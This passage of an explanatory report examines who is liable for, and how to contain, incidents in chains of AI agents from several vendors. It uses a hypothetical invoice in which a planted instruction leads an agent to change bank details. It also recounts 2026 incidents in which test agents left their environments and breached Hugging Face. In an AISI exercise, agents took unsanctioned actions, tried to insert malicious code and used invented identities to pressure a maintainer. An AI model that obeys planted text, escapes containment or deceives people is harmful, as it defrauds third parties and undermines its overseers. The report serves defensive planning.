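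OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists:

- start only programs described in a manifest, a file that states in advance what may run
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before they use changeable commands
- make marketplaces require security manifests signed by developers whose identity someone has verified

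The dangerous mode seems the easiest option to justify. Developers could still start any program they liked, but they would have to switch the mode on deliberately. It wouldn't help if a developer switched it on and forgot about it. A manifest would offer more protection but break more existing software.

The change is also less clearly Anthropic's responsibility alone than OX suggests. Anthropic created the design and still has influence over it, but it had already donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*), and the foundation could take up the question.

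#### What downstream maintainers did

The developers who build on MCP had to decide what to do in the meantime. OX's report lists ten vulnerable products and their status when it was published:

| Status | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Warning | Upsonic |
| Reported, with no fix listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |

Three out of ten is a poor result for an approach that relies on each developer, though some of the other seven may have released fixes later. The list also has at least one error, since Bisheng and Jaaz appear under the same vulnerability number.

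OX advises users to keep sensitive services off the public internet, run servers in a sandbox and disable affected products that have no fix. A deployer can do all of this without waiting for the dispute to end, if it knows which of its products start MCP servers this way. A company that buys an agent as a finished service may not know this.

### What contracts settle

A contract can assign a duty that the protocol does not assign, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The company in the invoice example has contracts with A and D. It can require A to keep logs, but it cannot enforce A's contract with B unless that contract gives it the right to.

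Contracts for AI products usually follow the software as a service (SaaS) model, in which a customer pays for access to software that the vendor runs. The vendor maintains the model and caps its liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* argues that this division was reasonable when a person made every important decision. It reports that experienced buyers of agents now ask for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results, and that vendors resist some of these terms but have begun to make concessions.

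#### How much a liability cap leaves uncovered

Vendors often limit their liability to the fees for a month or a year, according to Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*. Suppose the company pays A €3,000 a month and loses €400,000 to the fraudster:

| Limit in A's contract | Most the company can recover from A | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One month's fees | €3,000 | 0.75% |
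| One year's fees | €36,000 | 9% |
| Five times one year's fees | €180,000 | 45% |

The last row is a "supercap", a higher liability limit for particular kinds of harm, such as a data breach. The National Law Review describes supercaps as a compromise between unlimited liability and a limit too low to cover the customer's loss. It also recommends that vendors agree to keep logs, cooperate with audits and tell customers about safety incidents and important changes to a model. In the invoice chain, A could make these promises only for its own agent unless B had made the same promises to A.

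Some contracts require the customer to pay for claims against the vendor. Bennett Jones' *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* warns that a customer may bear the full cost of a claim even when the vendor's technology caused the harm.

A customer can ask to be covered under its vendor's insurance policy, but Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* cautions that the policy may not pay for a claim about AI, and advises customers to check what it covers. It also gives the vendors' argument that they need strict limits on liability to manage their risk. A vendor with 1,000 customers could face 1,000 claims from one faulty update, while each customer pays only a small fee.

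#### Where the 17% and 42% come from

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post by Mack for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, reports that only 17% of AI contracts include a performance warranty, a promise that the product will do what its documentation describes, compared with 42% of ordinary SaaS contracts. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. State of AI, an online compilation, dates the figures to March 2025.

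A second 17% in the same post is easy to confuse with the first:

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor will comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Contract caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

Loring and Sevener also report 17%, but for warranties of regulatory compliance, and they don't give the 42% figure. Anyone who cites their article for the comparison of performance warranties is therefore citing the wrong figure.

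Mack describes the AI contracts as a sampling from various vendors and doesn't say how many there were, so the precision of the 17% figure is unknown. The post also covers AI products in general and doesn't separate agents from the rest. The low figure may partly reflect vendors' opening offers, because TermScout says most vendors leave this warranty out of their first template and often add it during negotiation. A large company might obtain a warranty that a small one can't get.

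The liability caps differ much less between the two groups than the warranties do. A customer that moves from ordinary software to an AI product probably already had a cap, but is more likely to lose the promise that the product works as described.

#### A middle position

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) proposes that the vendor be responsible for producing what the contract describes, including testing and the use of approved models. The customer would be responsible for its data, its instructions and what it does with the result. The vendor couldn't excuse a failure by pointing out that an AI did the work.

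This division is sensible for a report or a piece of code, which the customer can inspect before using it, but an agent that edits a ledger makes the change before the customer can check it. Responsibility for the planted sentence is also hard to assign, since the invoice is the customer's data and resisting planted instructions is part of the vendor's work. The contract would have to cover this case explicitly. For example, B could agree to bear the loss if its agent obeys text in a document, as long as the company has kept its approval step for changes to bank details.

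### What law settles

Courts can hold a vendor responsible regardless of its contract with the customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant in the United States sued Workday, a vendor whose software screened candidates for many employers. Loring and Sevener report that in July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In May 2025 the court allowed the case to continue nationwide for older applicants. Neither decision found that Workday had discriminated.

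The reasoning could matter for AI agents because it depends on which task the employer has handed over. A vendor that takes over an employer's task, such as screening applicants, may also take on some of the legal duty. A court might not treat C the same way, since C only passes requests to a database. The employer can still face a claim, and its contract may require it to cover the vendor's costs.

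Loring and Sevener add that some lawyers want to apply strict product liability to agents, so that a person harmed by a defective product would not have to prove that the vendor was careless. This would help where the vendor holds all the evidence, but someone would still have to show which product in the chain was defective.

#### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties along a supply chain more directly, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company would meet the third condition if it turned a general assistant into a tool for rejecting job applicants. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its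 system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its own duties. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.

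If A sold an agent for screening applicants and built it on B's agent, A would need such an agreement with B. It is less clear whether A would also need one with C, which supplies B. If B's agent found a new supplier during a task, there would be no time to write an agreement before the agent used that supplier. In practice, A would have to limit B's agent to suppliers that already have agreements.

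The exemption leaves another gap because many MCP servers and development kits are open source. It reasonably spares volunteers paperwork for software they give away, but the provider then has to check that software with no right to help from its developers. The duties in Article 25, like the Act's logging duties, probably wouldn't apply to matching invoices.

### Government guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before they deploy it, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users act responsibly. It also asks organisations to divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and with outside parties such as model developers and tool providers.

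For the company in the invoice example, this would mean naming someone who is accountable for the agent's changes to the ledger and agreeing on A's duties before work begins. This advice is useful for a company with a few known suppliers, but a voluntary framework doesn't oblige C to cooperate.

Reid and colleagues, whose framework the Australian government funded, start by identifying who can apply a control for each risk. Where no existing party can, they describe what is missing. In their analysis, controls become harder for a deployer to apply as its agents start to work with other organisations and then with strangers on the open internet. A deployer should recognise the limits of what it can control and consider them when deciding whether to deploy at all.

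The paper doesn't recommend policy, so it proposes no law assigning the missing duties. Its approach still adds something to a list of a deployer's duties by separating the risks that a careful company can control from those that need an agreement among many companies.

### Vendor duties and deployer duties

The main argument for putting more duties on vendors is that they can see and change the product. B knows which tools its agent uses and which suppliers it depends on, and a single fix by B protects all its customers. The company can only test the agent from outside. If B also had to pay for the losses its agent causes, it would have a stronger reason to fix faults early and choose careful suppliers.

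The argument for giving duties to the deployer is that the company knows its own business. B can't know that employee 417 may match payments but not change bank details, or that one supplier's invoices are usually fraudulent. The company also decides whether an agent should have access to the ledger, and it benefits from the work the agent saves. A vendor that had to pay for every customer's loss would probably raise its prices, remove useful features or refuse risky customers. Small vendors and open-source developers might stop offering their tools.

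Both arguments support giving each duty to whoever can carry it out, and they mostly concern different safeguards. Vendors should handle the safeguards every customer needs, such as separate identities for agents, permission checks on each tool and logs that other companies can use. The deployer should set the limits that depend on its own staff and money. If the deployer can't see or change a safeguard, a contract clause that makes the deployer responsible for it only determines who pays for the damage.

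Suppliers that an agent chooses need a further rule. The company chose A, A chose B, and B chose C and E. Each vendor could be responsible to its own customer for the suppliers it brings in, as a building contractor often is for subcontractors. The company could then take its complaint to A alone, and A would have a reason to ask B which suppliers B's agent uses. B would also be responsible for the bridge between A2A and MCP, because B runs that software and is the only company that sees both sides of it.

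This rule is weaker when the vendor at the front of the chain is small. A may not have €400,000, and its insurance may exclude losses that an AI agent causes. The company would still need D to refuse unapproved changes to bank details, whatever A has promised.

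## Stopping an incident that crosses organisations

Suppose service D accepts changes to bank details without confirmation. Early one Saturday, a planted instruction leads vendor B's agent to replace suppliers' account numbers with a fraudster's. B could stop the agent but hasn't noticed the problem. D can see the changes, but they all come from vendor C. The company that stands to lose the money has nobody in the office.

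Containment means stopping an incident from spreading and removing the access that allowed it. It can be broken into six steps, each of which takes information and the power to act on it:

| Step | Information needed | Power needed | Who has them in the invoice chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | What normal activity looks like and what is happening now | To monitor a system and alert someone | D for the ledger, B for its agent |
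| Identify the agent and its operator | Records that link the harm to an agent | To obtain other companies' records | C can link the changes to B, and B can find the agent |
| Notify those affected | Who they are and how to reach them | To share details without breaking a contract | B knows A, and A knows the company |
| Cut off access | Which tasks and credentials are active | To stop the agent or refuse its requests | B, C, D and the company, each at a different point |
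| Find what remains | Everything the agent changed, created or passed on | To search every system it reached | Each party, for its own systems |
| Restore service | Evidence that someone has fixed the cause | To grant access again | B fixes its agent, and the company and D decide whether to reconnect C |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. The company can cut off access before it knows whose agent caused the damage.

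### A Saturday with vendor B's agent

In this hypothetical case, the agent changes two suppliers' records a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | B's agent makes the first change |
| 09:40 | D notices that many suppliers now share an account number and alerts the company's duty manager |
| 10:25 | C, which D named at once, traces the requests to B |
| 11:10 | C reaches someone at B who can stop the agent |
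| 11:20 | B stops the agent |

The agent runs for 140 minutes and changes 280 records. Identifying B and reaching the right person take 90 of those minutes, during which the agent changes 180 records. If B could stop its agent instantly instead of in ten minutes, it would prevent only 20 changes.

The duty manager could instead disconnect C from the ledger at 09:45, which would limit the damage to 90 records. She wouldn't need to know that B exists. But this would also stop the company's legitimate work through C, and B's agent could go on changing other customers' records. The company should therefore disconnect C first and keep looking for the source.

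B also has to do more than halt this copy of the agent, because another copy might pick up the remaining work, or vendor E might continue a task it had already received. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure to halt an agent, revoke its credentials and cancel its queued actions.

D can list the changed records and restore the old account numbers, but it can't recall payments that have already reached the fraudster's bank. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an action takes effect at another organisation, the first organisation has to rely on cooperation, a contract or the law to reverse it, all of which are much slower than an agent. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, which delay a transaction so that people can intervene. If D had held payments to new bank accounts for 24 hours, the company could have cancelled every fraudulent payment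 that Saturday, though a supplier that had really changed banks would have waited an extra day for its money.

Restoring the service is also risky because the invoice with the planted instruction may still be in the ledger. If B restarts its agent with the same work, the agent may read the instruction again. Before the company reconnects C, it needs B to identify the document that caused the problem, which B can do only if it recorded what its agent read. The company could then quarantine the invoice and reconnect C with read-only access at first.

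### How a deployer's reach shrinks

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers according to the minimum governance that the interacting agents share. A deployer can stop its own agents in every tier, but its power over the other agents shrinks:

| What the deployer wants | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share agreed rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
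| Stop the other agents involved | It can do so itself | It can do what the rules allow | It can only stop dealing with them |
| Learn who runs them | It already knows | It can use a shared identity system, if there is one | It may never find out |
| Obtain their records | It owns them | It can ask for what the rules require | It depends on goodwill or legal action |
| Reverse their actions | It can often do so itself | It can use an agreed cancellation or dispute procedure | It may have no practical remedy |

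If the company ran every agent in the invoice chain, one security team could carry out all six steps. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an orchestrating agent also shut down the agents it has started. Time limits would stop any that miss the signal, and caps on the number of agents would limit the damage in the meantime. Even if the company rented the language model from a vendor, the system would stay in the first tier, because the framework treats that as two organisations jointly deploying one agent.

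A company can leave the first tier without intending to. It might build a customer-service agent for people, and then a customer might send their own agent. The company now has an outside agent in its system that it can't inspect or shut down.

The invoice chain belongs in the second tier if all its suppliers have accepted common rules. If B's agent finds E during a task and E has accepted none of those rules, the link between B and E belongs in the third tier, even though the rest of the chain hasn't changed.

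#### Controls and gaps under agreed rules

In the second tier, Reid and colleagues divide the shared controls between an agreement that binds the organisations and infrastructure their agents use. The agreement can require participants to report incidents to each other and agree on a joint response plan in advance. They propose the plan for data leaks, but the companies in the invoice chain could use the same approach for fraudulent changes.

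Shared monitoring can reveal an incident that looks minor to each participant. Suppose B's agent changes three suppliers' account numbers at each of 40 customers, entering the same new number every time. No customer would find three changes unusual, but there would be 120 across all of them. D could notice this if all 40 customers used its ledger. Otherwise, somebody would have to combine reports from the different ledgers.

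Taint tracing, another shared control, labels data or instructions with their source and keeps the label as they pass between agents. Investigators could use it to find every agent that had received text from the fraudster's invoice, but they could not trace the text past the first supplier whose software dropped the label.

Circuit breakers are automatic limits that take effect when activity passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues propose them for shared resources and markets, escalating from slowing requests to pausing the whole system. They recommend keeping the thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them, but this also prevents honest vendors from knowing how close their agents are to a shutdown.

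The second tier still has gaps. The response plan may depend on identity systems that don't work together. No participant can test the whole system alone, because none can see inside the others' agents. The framework proposes joint tests in a shared environment, but describes the methods for running them as a subject of active research.

#### Controls and gaps without a common authority

In the third tier, a deployer mostly has to limit what its own agents can do. Reid and colleagues suggest a policy on which outside agents they may deal with, how much may be at stake and when they must withdraw, as well as hard limits on how often an agent acts and how much it spends. If B had allowed its agent only ten changes to bank details in each clock hour, the agent would have made 30 changes that Saturday instead of 280. But the right limit is hard to choose, because a company that has just taken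 over a competitor may have hundreds of legitimate changes to make in a day.

Operators of public tool registries can remove a compromised tool and notify the agents that use it, but this works only for agents that check the registry again. Revoking an agent's identity is harder. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that the credential is no longer valid. Systems without such a provider instead issue credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit long-running agents.

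The largest gap concerns incidents that spread through services many companies share, such as registries, identity providers and marketplaces. According to Reid and colleagues, no operator can stop such an incident alone. The operators have no forum to organise a joint response and no legal cover for one. It is also unclear what would protect an operator from claims for the interruption if it triggered a wide shutdown.

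Operators have precedents to copy in the circuit breakers of financial markets and the computer emergency response teams that coordinate responses to conventional cyberattacks. But a stock exchange can stop trading because it runs the market, and no organisation has that control over agents that meet on the open internet.

### Incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show which of the six steps took time when an agent's operator and the affected organisation were different.

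#### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that a system of AI agents broke into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had spread through several groups of its machines over a weekend.

Hugging Face removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who ran the agents or which model they used. It could do this because it controlled the systems under attack. Blocking the agents individually would have been much harder, since about 700 took part, according to a later investigation cited by Infosecurity Magazine.

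OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test and conducting its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's conference presentation. Each company had been working on only part of the incident until OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it found that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

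OpenAI identified the source of the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. Before the announcement, the public knew about the attack but not its source. Hugging Face had protected itself, but it couldn't shut down the agents or find out who else they had reached.

OpenAI could investigate both questions. It updated its notice (OpenAI, 2026) on 29 July to say it was working with the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check the effects on other third parties. The contents of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* list additional third parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used. This is the main reason to identify the operator even after the first victim is safe.

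Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. If it had stopped the tests then, Hugging Face might not have had a breach to contain.

In its search for what remained, Hugging Face tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that plans to investigate an incident with a vendor's model should therefore check beforehand that the vendor will allow it.

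#### The Medicare portal

The longest delay in these cases was at Services Australia, which received notice 84 days after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare portal. The agent had been researching government spending on medicines.

Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, but doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the access. If OpenAI found out on 9 September, it reported the access promptly but detected it late, which better monitoring would fix. If it found out on 19 June, it waited 83 days to report the access, and a duty to notify would fix that delay.

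#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a simpler job because it ran the agents, the machines and the monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

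On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The report confirms that AISI contained the incident within an hour of the alert by ending every run and isolating the machines. However, the unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, so some of it began up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI says that its general security monitoring raised the alert, and that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

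AISI could shut the agents down as soon as it detected the incident because it already knew who ran them. The people the agents contacted knew much less. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code without needing to know where it came from, but couldn't have turned off the agent behind those identities.

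Material from the agents also remained on GitHub after the runs ended. One agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents in the test found and used. Although this was the fastest of these cases, AISI couldn't complete the response alone. It could stop its own machines, but it had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

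#### Tests run by a contractor

Models from several laboratories also reached outside companies in other tests, some of them run by a contractor, Irregular. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI's disclosure came only days after both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted that their models were behind cybersecurity incidents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

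When a contractor tests a laboratory's model, stopping an incident can involve three organisations. The laboratory can block access to its model, the contractor can stop the test machines it runs, and the affected company can close its own systems. If the affected company notices first, it may trace the activity to the contractor but still not know which laboratory's model was involved. The laboratory and contractor should therefore agree before a test who will watch it, who can stop it and who will call anyone affected.

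| Case | Who ran the agents | When the activity happened | Who detected it | When the operator and affected organisation connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July, including a weekend before the 16th | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September |
| AISI's test | AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI, on 28 July | Before AISI published its report |

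### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The table doesn't prove that putting one organisation in charge makes containment faster. AISI controlled both the agents and the monitoring, but so did OpenAI, which still missed warning signs. The incidents also differed in size, and AISI's time is measured from a different starting point than the others.

These cases don't show how often agents in normal business use would cause such incidents, because most were tests or internal runs rather than commercial chains of suppliers connected through MCP or A2A. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards. AISI had also switched off some of the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access. Some of AISI's instructions were wrong, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the task as intended. Anthropic responded that the instructions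 placed no specific restrictions on internet use, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The Medicare agent, however, was doing ordinary research.

There is little independent evidence about the steps that matter most here. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs from earlier weeks and the days when OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were investigating the same event. The evidence on both comes mainly from the companies themselves.

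Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. That seems unlikely for the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before learning that OpenAI was involved.

Commercial cases may be missing partly because the systems are still rare. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected agents to work together. Companies also tend not to disclose their failures. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the invoice chain is safe.

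### Agreements that could speed up a response

Companies can agree on parts of their response before an incident, just as they assign other security duties in a contract. The four remedies below help with different steps, and the 2026 cases provide only indirect evidence for them.

#### Emergency contacts

Each supplier could name someone who is available at any hour and has the authority to stop its agents. If C had such a contact at B, it might reach that person in five minutes instead of 45. At two changes a minute, this would prevent 80 changes. A contact who could only take a message for a manager would help much less.

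A contact list helps only if the caller knows which organisation to call. Hugging Face couldn't have called OpenAI on 16 July because it didn't know OpenAI was involved. In the invoice chain, the company knows A and D but may never have heard of B, so each supplier would have to pass warnings to the next. Vendors could also publish an emergency address where strangers can report problems, though they would need staff to separate real warnings from spam.

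#### Notification deadlines

Suppose every contract in the invoice chain gives a supplier 72 hours to report an incident to its customer. B could take 72 hours to tell A, and A could take another 72 to tell the company. Both would meet their deadlines, but the company would hear about the fraud six days after B discovered it. The contracts should instead require A to forward an urgent warning at once.

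The starting point of the deadline also matters. If a 72-hour deadline had run from the first unauthorised access in the Medicare case, it would have passed on 21 June, and the notice would have been 81 days late. But a company can't report something it hasn't found. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that rarely checks its logs can meet it while its customers lose money. A contract could set the deadline from discovery and also require B to do a daily review of risky actions, such as changes to bank details.

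Reports written to a short deadline may be incomplete or wrong. One solution is to ask for a brief warning within an hour that identifies the agent, the time and the affected credentials, followed by a fuller report. Hugging Face published its disclosure while it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data, so its users could replace their access tokens without waiting for the result.

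Suppliers may still hesitate to give an early warning because it could be used against them in a claim. The Record says the Hugging Face incident is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Companies could agree that a warning isn't an admission of fault, but that agreement wouldn't bind a regulator or a customer outside the chain.

#### Joint drills

A joint response drill would test which access survives a shutdown, as a revocation drill does, and also whether people at different companies can find and understand one another. The company could plant a harmless instruction in a test invoice without telling B's duty staff, then time each of the six steps. The drill should include a false alarm so the companies learn how quickly they can restart an agent stopped by mistake.

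If B has 50 customers, it can't hold a separate drill with each one every month. It could hold one or two joint drills a year with all of them, though these might miss a problem with one customer's settings. Drills also can't include suppliers that an agent hasn't found yet, so a deployer that relies on drills has a reason to limit its agents to known suppliers.

#### Authority to suspend another firm's agent

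The strongest remedy would let one company suspend another's agent without waiting for permission. It could save the 90 minutes spent identifying and reaching B, but only if the company already knew which agent to suspend. A mistake would also hurt people who had no part in the decision, so the authority should depend on how much a suspension would stop:

| Suspension | Who could order it | Who suffers if it is wrong |
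|---|---|---|
| B's work for this company | The company | The company, and B to a small extent |
| B's calls to C's server | C | All of B's customers that depend on C |
| B's agent everywhere | B, or two affected customers together | All of B's customers |

Suppose any one of B's 50 customers could stop its agent for everyone, and each had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly in a given month. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that month would be:

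1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If two customers had to order the shutdown in the same month, the chance would fall to about 9%. The real chance could be higher because one confusing software update might alarm many customers at once. Waiting for a second approval would also delay the response to a real attack. Requiring a second approval makes sense for a shutdown that affects everyone, but not when the company only wants to stop B's work on its own ledger.

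A customer that isn't liable for a wrongful shutdown may order one too readily, because B and its other customers bear most of the cost. Making it liable for everyone's losses may instead lead it to wait until it is certain, by which time the money could be gone. The contract could protect a customer that acts in good faith on stated evidence, such as several suppliers suddenly sharing an account number, but make it pay if it had no reasonable grounds.

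A competitor might also abuse the power to suspend an agent to disrupt B's business, or an attacker might forge an emergency request to stop an agent that detects fraud. B should therefore verify who sent each request and keep a record of it. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. If it has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, another agent might pay it again. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints in long tasks so that people can return an agent to an earlier state, but this wouldn't reverse the payment.

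A temporary pause would limit the harm from a mistaken suspension. For example, the company could be allowed to suspend B's agent for 30 minutes, after which the agent would restart unless B or a second affected customer confirmed the problem. But if B's staff didn't answer the phone that Saturday, the agent would start changing account numbers again after half an hour. For actions such as changing bank details, the pause should therefore last until someone has checked.
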